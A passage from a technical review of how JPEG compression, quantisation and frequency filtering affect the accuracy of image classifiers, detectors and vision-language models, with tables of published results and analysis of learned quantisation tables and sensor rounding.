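| ResNet-50, accuracy | 75.3% | 63.4% | 66.9% | 70.5% | 73.2% |
| VGG-19, accuracy | 73.4% | 59.3% | 61.9% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| EfficientNet-B3, accuracy | 84.0% | 77.2% | 75.9% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, detection mAP | 35.4 | 20.4 | 28.5 | 31.4 | 29.1 |
| HRNetV2, segmentation mIoU | 40.6 | 25.0 | 32.3 | 34.1 | 34.8 |
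| MobileNetV2, segmentation mIoU | 29.5 | 13.9 | 21.2 | 24.7 | 19.1 |

A repair network works only from the compressed picture, so it cannot add facts about that picture and can only fill gaps with what is usual in other pictures. *Efficient JPEG Restoration in the Wavelet Domain via Mean Flows* (2026), which presents one such network, warns against reading the network's output as a faithful recovery of information absent from the file. The repair network and the classifier together are therefore another model for compressed pictures, and their joint score gives a second upper estimate of the lost information.

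That second estimate is sometimes much lower. Fine-tuning left EfficientNet-B3 4.2 points short, but targeted repair left it only 3.0 short. The shortfall fell from 6.3 to 3.9 for Faster R-CNN and from 10.4 to 4.8 for MobileNetV2's segmentation. For segmentation, then, more than half of the shortfall that would have been attributed to lost information after fine-tuning alone was recoverable.

Transfer tests by Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that the targeted repair network did more than learn to plant patterns that its own classifier responds to. A repair network trained with the small ResNet-18 raised the accuracy of the much larger ResNet-101 from 66.1% to 71.8%, compared with 73.0% for one trained with ResNet-101 itself. It also raised Faster R-CNN's score from 20.4 to 30.7. Patterns that worked only on ResNet-18 would be unlikely to help other networks this much. Ehrlich and colleagues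 also point out that the repair network never had access to labels, but this is only a partial safeguard, since the classifier's outputs for the original picture show how it classified that picture.

### When the remainder misleads

Fine-tuning can make a network worse. At JPEG quality 90, the MobileNetV2 segmentation network scored 29.4 before fine-tuning and 24.5 after it. Images at that quality hardly differ from the originals, so most of the loss that remains after fine-tuning this network reflects a poor training run.

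The remainder can also underestimate the lost information. At quality 90, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 76.6%, 1.2 points more than the original network got on original pictures, so the extra training had evidently improved it in general. Its remainder at quality 10 is 2.1 points measured against the original network, but 3.4 points measured against its own score at quality 90. The fine-tuned InceptionV3 did better at quality 50 than the original version did on clean pictures, which would make the lost information negative. The remainder is a dependable upper estimate only if the baseline gets the same extra training, as in the experiment by Janeiro and colleagues.

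A Durham University study shows the effects of both lost detail and unfamiliar artefacts. In *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression*, Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon retrained standard networks of the 2010s on JPEG images at fixed quality settings as low as 5. The shares in the last column are calculated from their scores.

| Task | Measure | Quality 95 | Quality 5, before retraining | Quality 5, after | Share recovered |
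|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation of street scenes | pixels correct | 0.911 | 0.782 | 0.879 | 75% |
| Segmentation of street scenes | mIoU | 0.454 | 0.265 | 0.374 | 58% |
| Object detection | mAP | 0.703 | 0.187 | 0.559 | 72% |
| Human pose | mAP | 0.711 | 0.098 | 0.454 | 58% |
| Depth from a single picture | error (lower is better) | 0.0588 | 0.0749 | 0.0599 | 93% |

The two segmentation rows describe the same network and pictures. Large areas such as road dominate the count of correct pixels, whereas mIoU weights every class equally. The lower recovery in mIoU suggests that retraining helped less with classes that cover few pixels. The depth figure probably overstates the recovery, because retraining at quality 50 cut the error to 0.0502, well below the original network's error at quality 95.

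Poyser and colleagues at Durham also tested a network that recognises human actions in video from single frames and from the motion between frames. Under fairly strong video compression, retraining lowered its overall accuracy from 70.9% to 67.1%, and the accuracy of the part that uses motion fell from 39.0% to 9.3%. Lost information cannot explain these drops, because the network had scored higher on the same compressed videos before retraining. The group suggests retraining only the part that uses single frames.

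### Compressing everything, including the training set

A developer who controls the whole system can compress all the pictures from the start. In *Deep Layers Beware*, Nayak and Friedland of Amazon fine-tuned one copy of EfficientNet-B0 on the original version of a dataset and another on a JPEG version, then tested each on pictures like those it had trained on. Both copies made ten passes through their training data, so the difference between their scores is a fair measure of the accuracy still lost to compression when the artefacts are familiar.

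Accuracy fell only slightly for ordinary photographs. On a set of cat and dog breeds it went from 91.8% to 91.7%, although the files shrank to 14% of their original size. On a large collection of scenes it went from 68.2% to 67.8%, with files at 22% of their original size. Accuracy fell much more on tiny pictures, from 96.2% to 85.2% on CIFAR10 and from 83% to 64% on CIFAR100. Nayak and Friedland's explanation is that pictures of 32 by 32 pixels contain no superfluous detail. There is no score for a network trained on originals and tested on compressed pictures, so the experiment does not show how much such a mismatch would have reduced accuracy.

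*Scaling Training Data with Lossy Image Compression* (2024) compares networks trained at six compression strengths of JPEG XL, a newer format than JPEG, and tests each network at all six. Accuracy was usually highest when training and test compression matched. It fell most when networks trained on lightly compressed pictures were tested on heavily compressed ones, and fell less when the training pictures were somewhat more compressed.

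JPEG compression did not improve results on noisy pictures, though Nayak and Friedland had also hoped it would clean them up by discarding faint fine detail. Their classifier scored 0.96 on clean pictures, 0.79 on noisy ones and 0.76 on noisy ones after JPEG compression. The strength of the noise helps to explain this. They multiplied each pixel value by a random number and added the result to the pixel. In a mid-grey area, this gives errors with a standard deviation of about 90 levels, even if values outside the valid range are clipped. The DCT coefficients of such noise are about as large. At quality 50, JPEG deletes only coefficients below about 60, and for most patterns the limit is lower, so much of the noise would survive along with the picture. Compression did not speed up training either.

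### Tasks that depend on faint traces

How much information a given quality setting destroys depends on the task. Ehrlich and colleagues tested two detectors of AI-generated pictures, which rely on faint traces left by image generators. One detector's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 54% at quality 10, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning brought it back to 90%, but both kinds of artefact removal left it at exactly 50%. Artefact removal probably erases the generator's traces or covers them with its own.

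The other detector, which judges small patches of a picture, fell from 94% to 50% at quality 10 and reached only 53% after fine-tuning. Even at quality 90 it reached only 59%. The traces it relies on may not survive any compression, or the detector may not have learned to find those that remained, and these scores don't show which explanation is right.

*Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trains a detector to give consistent results for clean and degraded versions of a picture, starting from DINOv2, a large image model that Meta trained without labels. This reduced the average performance drop under JPEG, blur and resizing from 22.2 points to 12.2. The detector improved most on JPEG pictures, by between 15.7 and 17.9 points, so a large part of the earlier loss under JPEG was due to distribution shift, even in a task that depends on high-frequency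 detail.

### Large pretrained models

Training on hundreds of millions of pictures might expose a model to so many artefacts that little distribution shift remains. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested this on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. They split the performance loss in the same way, into a "generalization gap" and an "information gap". They state that the information gap they measure is only an upper bound, which depends on the training set-up.

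Their compression was extreme, with JPEG qualities between 1 and 6. They fine-tuned the image-processing part of the model Qwen2.5-VL and used two sets of questions. The questions in POPE are about whether a named object is in the picture, and those in SEEDBench are multiple-choice and cover topics such as number, position and written text.

| Codec | POPE, points lost | POPE, points recovered | SEEDBench, points lost | SEEDBench, points recovered |
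|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 36.3 | 29.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| ELIC, a neural codec | 9.8 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| MS-ILLM, a generative codec | 24.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 2.4 |

Under JPEG, fine-tuning recovered 81% of the loss on POPE but only 28% on SEEDBench. Coarse shapes and colours may be enough to tell that a picture contains a dog, but counting distant people or reading a sign requires detail that JPEG has removed at these settings. On SEEDBench, fine-tuning recovered least for the generative codec, perhaps because such codecs fill gaps with plausible invented detail, which a model cannot easily distinguish from real detail.

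Zhang and colleagues compared models of 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters from one family, and of 3, 7 and 32 billion from another, and found that the larger models did not consistently lose less performance. Adaptation carried over to some unfamiliar codecs. A version of Qwen2.5-VL trained on JPEG and the two neural codecs also improved on images compressed with HM, a conventional codec it had not been trained on.

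At ordinary settings the losses are much smaller. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to an average of 65.1% over JPEG qualities from 30 to 70, and that of a classifier built on DINOv2 fell from 86.6% to 84.6%. The old ResNet-50 lost only about 1 point over the same range in Ehrlich and colleagues' tests, though this smaller loss could be because the images were shrunk and compressed in a different order.

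The same paper describes fine-tuning CLIP to represent a compressed picture in nearly the same way as the original. A second term in the training objective keeps the representations of clean pictures from changing, and accuracy on those pictures stayed at 68.0%. Without that term, the representations of each picture's versions almost coincided, but accuracy fell to 0.16%, presumably because the model now represented all pictures alike. Similar representations therefore don't prove that accuracy has recovered. The paper does not report the fine-tuned model's accuracy on compressed pictures, so it is still unknown how much of CLIP's 3.3-point loss comes from missing information and how much from distribution shift.

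## JPEG redesigned for neural networks: which frequencies do classifiers need?

JPEG's standard quantisation tables suit the human eye. If a classifier needs fine patterns more than people do, a table that gives them more of the file should raise accuracy at the same file size. Unlike fine-tuning, a new table changes the compressed picture and not the network, so any gain at equal file size must come from a better choice of what to discard.

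### A table built from statistics

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) were early advocates of this idea in *DeepN-JPEG*. The accuracy of an AlexNet trained on JPEG files of quality 100 fell by about 9 points when it classified pictures at quality 20. They attributed the drop to lost fine detail, and illustrated this with a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. After they deleted the six finest of the 64 DCT patterns from every block, the network's label changed from "junco" to "robin". The example is weak because the network gave "junco" a probability of only 19% before the deletion and "robin" only 16% after it.

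Their measurements suggest instead that classifiers rely more on coarse patterns. They increased the steps for one group of patterns at a time and kept all other steps at 1. Accuracy began to fall when the steps rose above 5 for the six patterns with the most variable coefficients, which are mostly coarse patterns in photographs. For the 36 least variable patterns, accuracy held with steps of up to about 60.

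DeepN-JPEG uses finer quantisation steps for frequencies whose coefficients vary more across a sample of pictures from every class. Its files were about 3.5 times smaller than JPEG files of quality 100, and networks classified them with nearly the same accuracy. Ordinary JPEG reaches that size at quality 50 or below, where every network Liu and colleagues tested lost accuracy.

### How J4D learns its tables

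Zheng, Salamah and colleagues (2026), in *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision*, replaced the statistical rule with training. Their method, J4D, adjusts only the 64 step sizes for brightness and the 64 for colour. The classifier has already been trained and stays fixed. J4D compresses and decompresses a batch of pictures, passes them to the classifier, and changes the steps by gradient descent to reduce

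classification loss + λ × file size in bits per pixel.

A large λ favours small files and a small λ favours accuracy.

Ordinary rounding gets in the way of gradient descent. As a step size grows, the whole number stored for a coefficient stays the same for a while and then jumps, so its slope reveals nothing about which coefficients a slightly larger step would delete. J4D replaces rounding with a weighted average. For a coefficient F and a step q, the multiple iq gets the weight

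P(i) = exp(−α(F − iq)²) / Σ exp(−α(F − jq)²), summed over all j,

and the soft-rounded value is Σ iq P(i). The constant α controls how sharp the rounding is. With a step of 1, a coefficient of 0.6 stays at 0.60 when α is 1, becomes 0.88 when α is 10, and becomes 1.00 when α is 100. Zheng and colleagues used 100 throughout, so the pictures in training differ very little from real JPEG output, but every operation has a slope.

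J4D also uses a formula to estimate file size. For each coefficient, it takes the rounded values from all the blocks of a picture and calculates their entropy, the smallest average number of bits per value that a lossless code could achieve. If 90% of the values are 0 and the rest are split evenly between 1 and −1, the entropy is about 0.57 bits. JPEG stores the lowest-frequency coefficient as a difference from its value in the previous block, so for that coefficient J4D uses the entropy of the differences.

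The method produces an ordinary pair of quantisation tables. A JPEG file includes its tables, so any JPEG decoder can read the compressed file. In their main tests, Zheng and colleagues chose each rounded value at random according to the weights P(i), but ordinary rounding with the learned tables gave almost identical accuracy.

### What the new tables gained

The tests cover CUB200 (photographs of 200 bird species), ImageNet-1K (the usual 1,000 classes) and segmentation on Pascal VOC (everyday scenes). Zheng and colleagues shrank the pictures before compressing them and kept colour at full resolution. Swin-T, in the table, is a transformer, a network that compares patches of a picture with one another instead of sliding small filters across it.

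| Dataset | Network | Bits per pixel | Score, default table | Score, J4D | Bits per pixel at equal score, default and J4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | ResNet18 | 0.2 | 34.9% | 46.0% | 8.74 and 1.74 |
| CUB200 | MobileNetV2 | 0.25 | 40.9% | 52.5% | 8.74 and 2.62 |
| CUB200 | MNasNet | 0.25 | 41.0% | 50.0% | 8.74 and 1.75 |
| ImageNet-1K | MobileNetV2 | 2.0 | 69.5% | 70.4% | 10.10 and 5.15 |
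| ImageNet-1K | MNasNet | 1.9 | 71.2% | 72.0% | 10.10 and 4.07 |
| ImageNet-1K | ConvNeXt-tiny | 1.9 | 78.2% | 79.5% | 10.10 and 5.88 |
| ImageNet-1K | Swin-T | 2.0 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 10.10 and 5.04 |
| Pascal VOC | DeepLabv3-MobileNet | 0.27 | 39.9 mIoU | 46.2 mIoU | 7.55 and 1.58 |
| Pascal VOC | DeepLabv3-ResNet50 | 0.27 | 47.0 mIoU | 52.7 mIoU | 7.55 and 2.27 |

The last column, with savings of up to 80%, is the less informative of the two comparisons. It starts from default files of 7.55 to 10.10 bits per pixel, well above the ImageNet average of 5.2. At those sizes, accuracy hardly depends on file size, so a very small gain in accuracy can offset a large cut in size. With the default table, MobileNetV2 gains only 2.3 points on ImageNet when the file grows from 2 to 10 bits per pixel.

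At equal file size, J4D regained between 36% and 54% of the loss on CUB200, between 35% and 40% on ImageNet and about a fifth on Pascal VOC, with the loss measured from the default table's score at its largest file size. So a substantial part of the damage came from which information the default table discarded, and a better table helped without retraining the network. The gains of under a point on ImageNet deserve some caution, because Zheng and colleagues ran many combinations of λ and starting table and plotted the best results.

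They also show pictures compressed to equal bit rates. In two ImageNet examples, the J4D version keeps more edge detail or makes the object stand out more from the background, and MobileNetV2 labels it correctly but mislabels the default version. Two segmentation examples show the same pattern.

### Finer steps for fine patterns

The learned tables support this. At 0.3 bits per pixel on CUB200, they generally have smaller steps than the default table for high frequencies and larger steps for low ones, so J4D uses more of the file for fine patterns and less for coarse ones.

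This need not contradict DeepN-JPEG, where the coarse patterns needed the finest steps, because the two experiments measure different things. Liu and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when a step grows, while J4D measures how much it falls for each bit saved. Coarse patterns have large coefficients, which take up many bits, so a classifier can be most sensitive to errors in coarse patterns and still gain when an encoder uses slightly fewer bits for them and more for fine ones.

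Some of the gain in accuracy may also come simply from pictures that are closer to the originals, regardless of which frequencies classifiers need. In coding theory, roughly equal steps for all frequencies give the lowest pixel error for a given file size. The standard tables use unequal steps to suit the eye, so a table with more equal steps should improve PSNR. Zheng and colleagues report that tables trained for MobileNetV2 on ImageNet did have lower distortion than default JPEG at the same size.

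A table optimised for PSNR alone, at the same file size, would show how much of the benefit comes from lower pixel error. DeepN-JPEG includes a rough version of this comparison. A table with one step size for all frequencies lowered AlexNet's accuracy when files were 1.5 to 2 times smaller than at quality 100, a smaller saving than DeepN-JPEG achieved without losing accuracy. This suggests that pixel error isn't the whole explanation, although the result concerns one old network and a different range of file sizes.

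The learned tables also work for networks they were not made for. A single pair of tables trained for all three CUB200 networks did about as well as pairs trained for each one, and tables made for Swin-T beat the default at every file size when the classifier was ConvNeXt-tiny, which uses sliding filters. Tables that mainly exploited one network's peculiarities would transfer less well. Either these networks have similar needs or the default table is inefficient for all of them, but these results don't show which.

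### Taking frequencies away

A simpler test removes a band of frequencies. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) used a Fourier transform, which describes the whole picture, rather than one block, as a sum of waves. They arranged the waves on a grid with the coarsest at the centre and drew a circle of radius r around it. They then rebuilt the picture from the waves inside the circle to get a low-frequency version, and from those outside it to get a high-frequency version.

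With r = 12 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found images whose low-frequency version looks like the original to a person but was mislabelled by a ResNet-18. The network correctly labelled the high-frequency version, in which a person can make out almost nothing. The eight published examples show that this can happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them.

Next they trained networks on only one version of the pictures and tested them on the originals. Guessing would score 10%, and an ordinary network scored 85.6%.

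| Radius r | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

A circle of radius 4 contains only about 5% of the waves in a 32-by-32-pixel picture, but a network trained on those waves alone classified most originals correctly. The high-frequency column is harder to interpret. Those networks reached 94% to 99% on their own training pictures, but the originals also contain strong coarse patterns that were absent from those pictures. The low scores on the originals may reflect this distribution shift more than a lack of useful detail in the high frequencies.

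Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, avoided the mismatch between training and test pictures by filtering both in the same way. On ImageNet, a network that received only coarse blobs of colour was more than 30% accurate. Another reached about 50% using only fine detail so faint that they had to amplify it for it to be visible in print. Low and high frequencies therefore each carry enough information to identify many objects, and a network trained on ordinary pictures can learn to use both.

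The frequencies that ordinary networks use depend on the task. When Wang and colleagues gave a detector trained on unfiltered COCO scenes only the low frequencies, its mean average precision fell from 35.6 to 27.5. With only the high frequencies, it fell to 10.7. They suggest that detecting small objects depends more on fine detail.

Newer classifiers depend less on fine texture than older ones, at least for broad categories. Burgert and colleagues applied a smoothing filter that roughly halves high-frequency energy but spares strong edges. A basic ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy, ConvNeXtV2 and a vision transformer kept 92%, and CLIP kept 95%, close to the 98% that people kept. The same filter substantially lowered the accuracy of ResNet50s trained on satellite pictures, where fields and housing differ mainly in texture.

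*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large open version of CLIP, on pictures blurred with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. This blur removes about 85% of the strength of a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels and nearly all of one that repeats every 4. Accuracy on 17 sets of distorted and stylised pictures fell only from 78% to 72%, the same score people got after seeing each picture for a fifth of a second.

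The model's mistakes also became more like human ones. Its agreement with people about which pictures were hard rose from 0.28 to 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between people was 0.43. The model had evidently been using fine detail to get some answers right that people could not get in that time. But these tests use 16 broad categories, and telling a bird from a boat takes much less detail than telling CUB200's birds apart, which may be why J4D's largest gains were on CUB200.

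### Adding noise at one frequency

Yin and colleagues also added a wave pattern of a single frequency to every picture in the test set, with a random sign in each colour channel, and measured the error rate. They repeated this for each frequency to map the network's sensitivity. All the patterns have the same total strength, so the pixel error stays constant as the frequency changes. On ImageNet, that strength is roughly 18 levels out of 255 per pixel, or a PSNR of about 23 dB.

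A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some patterns cut its accuracy below 30%. Training on pictures with random noise made it much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. This may explain why noise training lowered accuracy under fog and low contrast in Ford and colleagues' tests, since both mostly alter low frequencies.

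A classifier that can manage without fine detail can still fail when spurious fine detail is added. CLIP loses little when blur removes fine detail, yet *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that added fine patterns easily disrupt it. Adversarial changes of at most 2 levels out of 255, confined to middle and high frequencies, did as much damage as changes of up to 16 levels confined to low frequencies.

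In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) filtered adversarial pictures down to their coarse part and gradually restored the finer frequencies. The harm to convolutional networks appeared with the middle and high frequencies, while vision transformers were already harmed at low and middle ones. CLIP's usual versions are also transformers, so its sensitivity to fine patterns suggests that training matters as well as architecture, though the two studies also used different pictures and tests.

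Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found similar variety in vision-language models. They showed each model noise restricted to one band of frequencies, asked whether it could see a pattern, and looked for the contrast at which it answered yes half the time. Most models were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. The answers also depended on how the question was worded, so these results reflect how the models handle language as well as their vision.

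### Compression as a filter against attacks

JPEG discards fine detail, so it should remove adversarial changes that lie mainly there, and several groups have proposed it as a defence. It helps against attackers who ignore the compression, but *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks designed to account for it. When no pixel value could change by more than 4 levels out of 255, a ResNet50 behind JPEG was 5.2% accurate and a vision transformer 0.9%. At 8 levels, both were below 0.3%. Codecs that fill in realistic detail held up better, with up to 39% accuracy at 4 levels, but they redraw the picture as well as filtering it. JPEG probably fails because, as Yin and colleagues found, an ordinary network is vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so an attacker can use the ones that compression keeps. Attacks on such a network do contain more fine detail than natural pictures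 do, but where the changes lie depends on the network and the attack, and adversarial training even shifts successful attacks towards low frequencies.

### Does a loss under JPEG prove reliance on fine detail?

Besides removing high-frequency detail, JPEG adds block edges, shifts colours and, at low quality, rounds coarse patterns heavily. The fine-tuning results show that unfamiliar artefacts account for part of the loss in accuracy. A drop in accuracy under JPEG therefore does not establish that a classifier relies on high frequencies, though people often infer that it does.

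Yin and colleagues tested the inference directly in their appendix. They trained some networks with a low-pass filter in front, which removes fine detail from every training and test picture. If JPEG lowered accuracy by removing fine detail, these networks should lose less accuracy under JPEG than ordinary ones. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures and average accuracy under JPEG across the benchmark's five levels.

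| Dataset | Training | Clean | JPEG | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.3% | 80.1% | 16.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-pass filter | 92.4% | 84.1% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 93.7% | 90.8% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.2% | 66.3% | 9.9 |
| ImageNet | Low-pass filter | 70.8% | 56.9% | 13.9 |
| ImageNet | Random noise | 74.3% | 70.0% | 4.3 |

The prediction holds on CIFAR-10 but fails on ImageNet. The ImageNet filter keeps only waves that repeat every 10 pixels or more, roughly the four coarsest of JPEG's 64 patterns. A network behind that filter receives almost no fine detail, yet JPEG still lowered its accuracy by 14 points, so most of that loss must come from damage to coarse patterns.

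The quality settings probably explain why the two datasets disagree. JPEG mainly affects fine patterns at the CIFAR-10 benchmark's qualities of 40 to 80, but it also damages coarse ones at ImageNet-C's 7 to 25. The filter was also milder on CIFAR-10, where it kept waves as short as about 5 pixels. Noise training pushes a network towards low frequencies, like the filter, but it gave the smallest loss on both datasets, so a preference for coarse patterns evidently doesn't determine on its own how a network copes with JPEG.

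A better control would match JPEG's pixel error. For each test picture and quality setting, the tester would measure the PSNR of the JPEG version, then apply a low-pass filter to the original, adjusting the filter's cut-off until the PSNR was the same. The filtered picture would lose fine detail but keep its coarse patterns, and it would have no block edges or colour shifts. If accuracy fell much further under JPEG than under the filter, JPEG's faults other than the loss of fine detail would have to account for the difference.

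If accuracy fell at least as far under the filter as under JPEG, the answer would be less clear, because a filter, like blur, weakens strong outlines more than JPEG does. Testing two more versions of each picture would help. For the first, the tester would delete only the coefficients that JPEG rounds to zero, leaving the rest unrounded and colour at full resolution. For the second, the tester would round only the coefficients of the four coarsest patterns, using JPEG's steps, and leave the others unchanged. If the inference about fine detail is right, the first version should account for most of the loss in accuracy. Yin and colleagues' figures suggest that it would at quality 50 on small pictures, but that the second version would account for a good part of the loss at quality 10 on ImageNet.

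## The Fraunhofer taxonomy: do the two operators resemble real cameras and archives?

Results under posterisation and JPEG compression apply to cheap cameras and old archives only if they produce similar faults. Becker and colleagues at Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, sort image faults by appearance and by the stage of the imaging path that mainly causes them.

Becker and colleagues put JPEG in a group called "compression / quantization", along with banding and lost bits, and name the image signal processor, renderer or codec as the usual cause. The same group includes "quantization", the operator in their collection closest to posterisation. They attribute most noise and blur to the sensor and optics. A tester who followed their scheme would therefore imitate a poor sensor with noise and blur, whereas Swingler uses posterisation.

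These labels are partly a matter of convention, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge for mixed cases. But researchers who simulate raw sensor readings make a similar distinction. *RDDM* (2025), on restoring photographs from raw data, leaves JPEG out of its simulated faults because JPEG compression doesn't match what a sensor produces. The benchmark in *RAW-Adapter* (2025) applies poor light, blur, noise and sensor damage to raw data and leaves out faults from the image signal processor.

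### Measured strength

Becker and colleagues applied 59 operators from three collections, at five levels each, to 5,000 COCO pictures and measured the damage. The table gives some of their PSNR values for ImageNet-C-style operators, next to ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C itself. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different photographs.

| Corruption | PSNR, level 1 | PSNR, level 5 | ResNet-50, average error |
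|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 28.1 dB | 24.4 dB | 47% |
| Pixelation | 27.7 dB | 23.5 dB | 55% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 dB | 20.7 dB | 62% |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 dB | 10.6 dB | 71% |
| Brightness | 21.7 dB | 9.4 dB | 32% |
| Fog | 13.9 dB | 11.8 dB | 54% |

In ImageNet-C, the strongest JPEG compression changes pixel values less than the mildest Gaussian noise. JPEG's root-mean-square error grows from 10 to 15 levels out of 255, and the noise's from about 20 to 75. When noise does more harm than JPEG in ImageNet-C, part of the reason is therefore that the noise is much stronger. Posterisation with middle rounding would cover JPEG's PSNR range at roughly seven to five levels per channel.

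Pixel error is still a poor guide to difficulty. Brightening changes nearly every pixel but leaves most outlines in place, and ResNet-50 performed best on it. Becker and colleagues also used LPIPS, which compares pictures by a neural network's internal signals and is 0 for identical pictures. By that measure, JPEG (0.22 to 0.42) was about as strong as fog (0.21 to 0.40), although fog's PSNR was about 13 dB lower.

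In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) used PSNR and a measure of structural similarity to set the strengths of ten corruptions. Even so, at the highest level, one of their CLIP-based classifiers was 5% accurate under Gaussian noise and 47% accurate when patches of the picture were hidden.

### When the operator does not do what its name suggests

Becker and colleagues' second collection comes from research on how people judge image quality, and two of its rows look wrong. Its JPEG operator has a PSNR of 4.9 dB at the mildest level and 0.5 dB at the strongest. Comparing an all-black picture with an all-white one gives 0 dB. At 0.5 dB the typical error is about 241 levels out of 255, but even at quality 2, libjpeg keeps each block's average brightness within about 16 levels of the original.

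The "quantization" operator has the opposite problem, as it probably left the pictures unchanged. Its PSNR is 50 dB at all five levels, whereas real posterisation with middle rounding reaches 50 dB only with about 91 values per channel. The other two measures show no change. Becker and colleagues call such entries "identity-like or metric-saturated". A mismatch between code that stores pixel values from 0 to 1 and code that expects 0 to 255 could cause both faults.

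If the same code produced the pictures for a robustness test, a network would appear perfectly robust to quantisation. Measuring PSNR first would expose the fault. With eight levels and middle rounding, for example, PSNR should be near 29 dB on ordinary photographs.

The third collection's operators are also software, but they imitate damage to a camera's lens, sensor, ISP and circuit board. Becker and colleagues tested networks that find and label objects, and report that these failures caused abrupt losses in performance, unlike those under ordinary corruptions. Image quality can also fall abruptly. For faults in the cable that carries the image data, PSNR falls from 32.9 to 22.6 dB between the first two severity levels, much more than it falls across all five levels of JPEG compression.

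### How a sensor rounds

Posterisation rounds a finished picture, but a sensor's converter rounds before the ISP applies its brightness curve, while the numbers are still proportional to the amount of light. *DI-Retinex* (2024), a paper on brightening dark photographs, models the curve as a power of about 1/2.2. If the converter returns the whole number n and its highest possible number is N, the finished value is

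255 × (n/N)^(1/2.2).

A 4-bit converter has 16 levels, so N is 15 and the first level above black is 255 × (1/15)^(1/2.2), or about 74. Posterisation to 16 levels spaces them evenly from 0 to 255, so they are only 17 apart.

| Level number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit converter, then curve | 0 | 74 | 102 | 123 | 140 | 192 | 247 | 255 |
| 16 even levels | 0 | 17 | 34 | 51 | 68 | 136 | 238 | 255 |

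The converter has very few levels for shadows and many for highlights. If it rounds to the nearest level, any pixel that would have been darker than about 54 in the finished picture turns black. A black dog with values from 20 to 50 would become a uniform black patch, whereas evenly spaced levels would leave it three shades. A white bird with values from 230 to 250 would get three shades from the converter and only two from evenly spaced levels.

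A converter with equal steps needs 15^2.2, or about 387, steps to make its first step as small as the one from 0 to 17, and that takes 9 bits. Posterisation to 16 levels therefore preserves much more shadow detail than a 4-bit sensor would. The exact numbers vary between cameras, since many ISPs adjust brightness differently in different parts of the image.

*Towards Low Light Enhancement with RAW Images* (2021) shows that rounding dark raw pictures to 8 bits lowers the PSNR of the restored pictures far more when it is done before brightening than after. Rounding after brightening lowered the PSNR only from 28.63 to 28.47 dB.

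Posterisation resembles the result of brightening an underexposed 8-bit picture. If all the picture's values lie below 32, each channel has at most 32 levels, and multiplying them by 8 leaves them 8 apart. This fault comes from bad exposure followed by editing, so an expensive camera can produce it as easily as a cheap one.

### Noise hides the steps

Sensor noise enters before the converter rounds, so it acts as dither, breaking up flat steps into grain. Suppose the light from one patch of sky corresponds to 3.4 converter steps and the light from the next to 3.6. Without noise, every pixel in the first patch reads 3 and every pixel in the second reads 4, which creates a false edge. If noise shifts each value at random by up to half a step either way before rounding, 40% of the first patch's pixels read 4 and the rest read 3, so their average is 3.4 again and the false edge disappears.

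Part of this noise arises because photons arrive at random, so the count in a cell that collects N electrons on average varies by about √N. A small cell that holds at most 5,000 electrons might collect 250 in a fairly dark area, give or take 16. A 10-bit converter divides the cell's range into steps of about 5 electrons, so the noise covers several steps and hides them. With a 4-bit converter, each step is 333 electrons, and the noise would be too weak to prevent banding.

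Small, cheap sensors collect less light, so noise makes up more of their signal. Their pictures should therefore look grainy rather than banded, unless the converter is unusually coarse. The ISP may then smooth away the grain, but this also removes fine texture.

Adding noise to a finished picture doesn't fully solve the problem either. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) reports that such noise is nearly as strong in dark areas as in bright ones, whereas real sensor noise depends on the amount of light. A more faithful operator would undo the brightness curve, add noise that depends on brightness, round the result and reapply the curve.

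### Classifiers behind a converter with few bits

Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson (2017), in *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision*, built a tool that turns an ordinary picture back into approximate raw readings and then simulates a chosen sensor and image signal processor. They wanted to know how much energy a camera could save if it took pictures only for computers. They tested eight vision programs and retrained the neural networks among them on the simulated pictures.

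The test compared linear converters, which have equal steps, with logarithmic converters, which have small steps for dark values and large steps for bright ones. With logarithmic steps, ResNet20's error on CIFAR-10 rose only from 8.2% to 8.42% when the converter went from 8 bits (256 levels) to 5 bits (32 levels). Five bits were enough for all eight programs, and 4 or 3 were enough for some.

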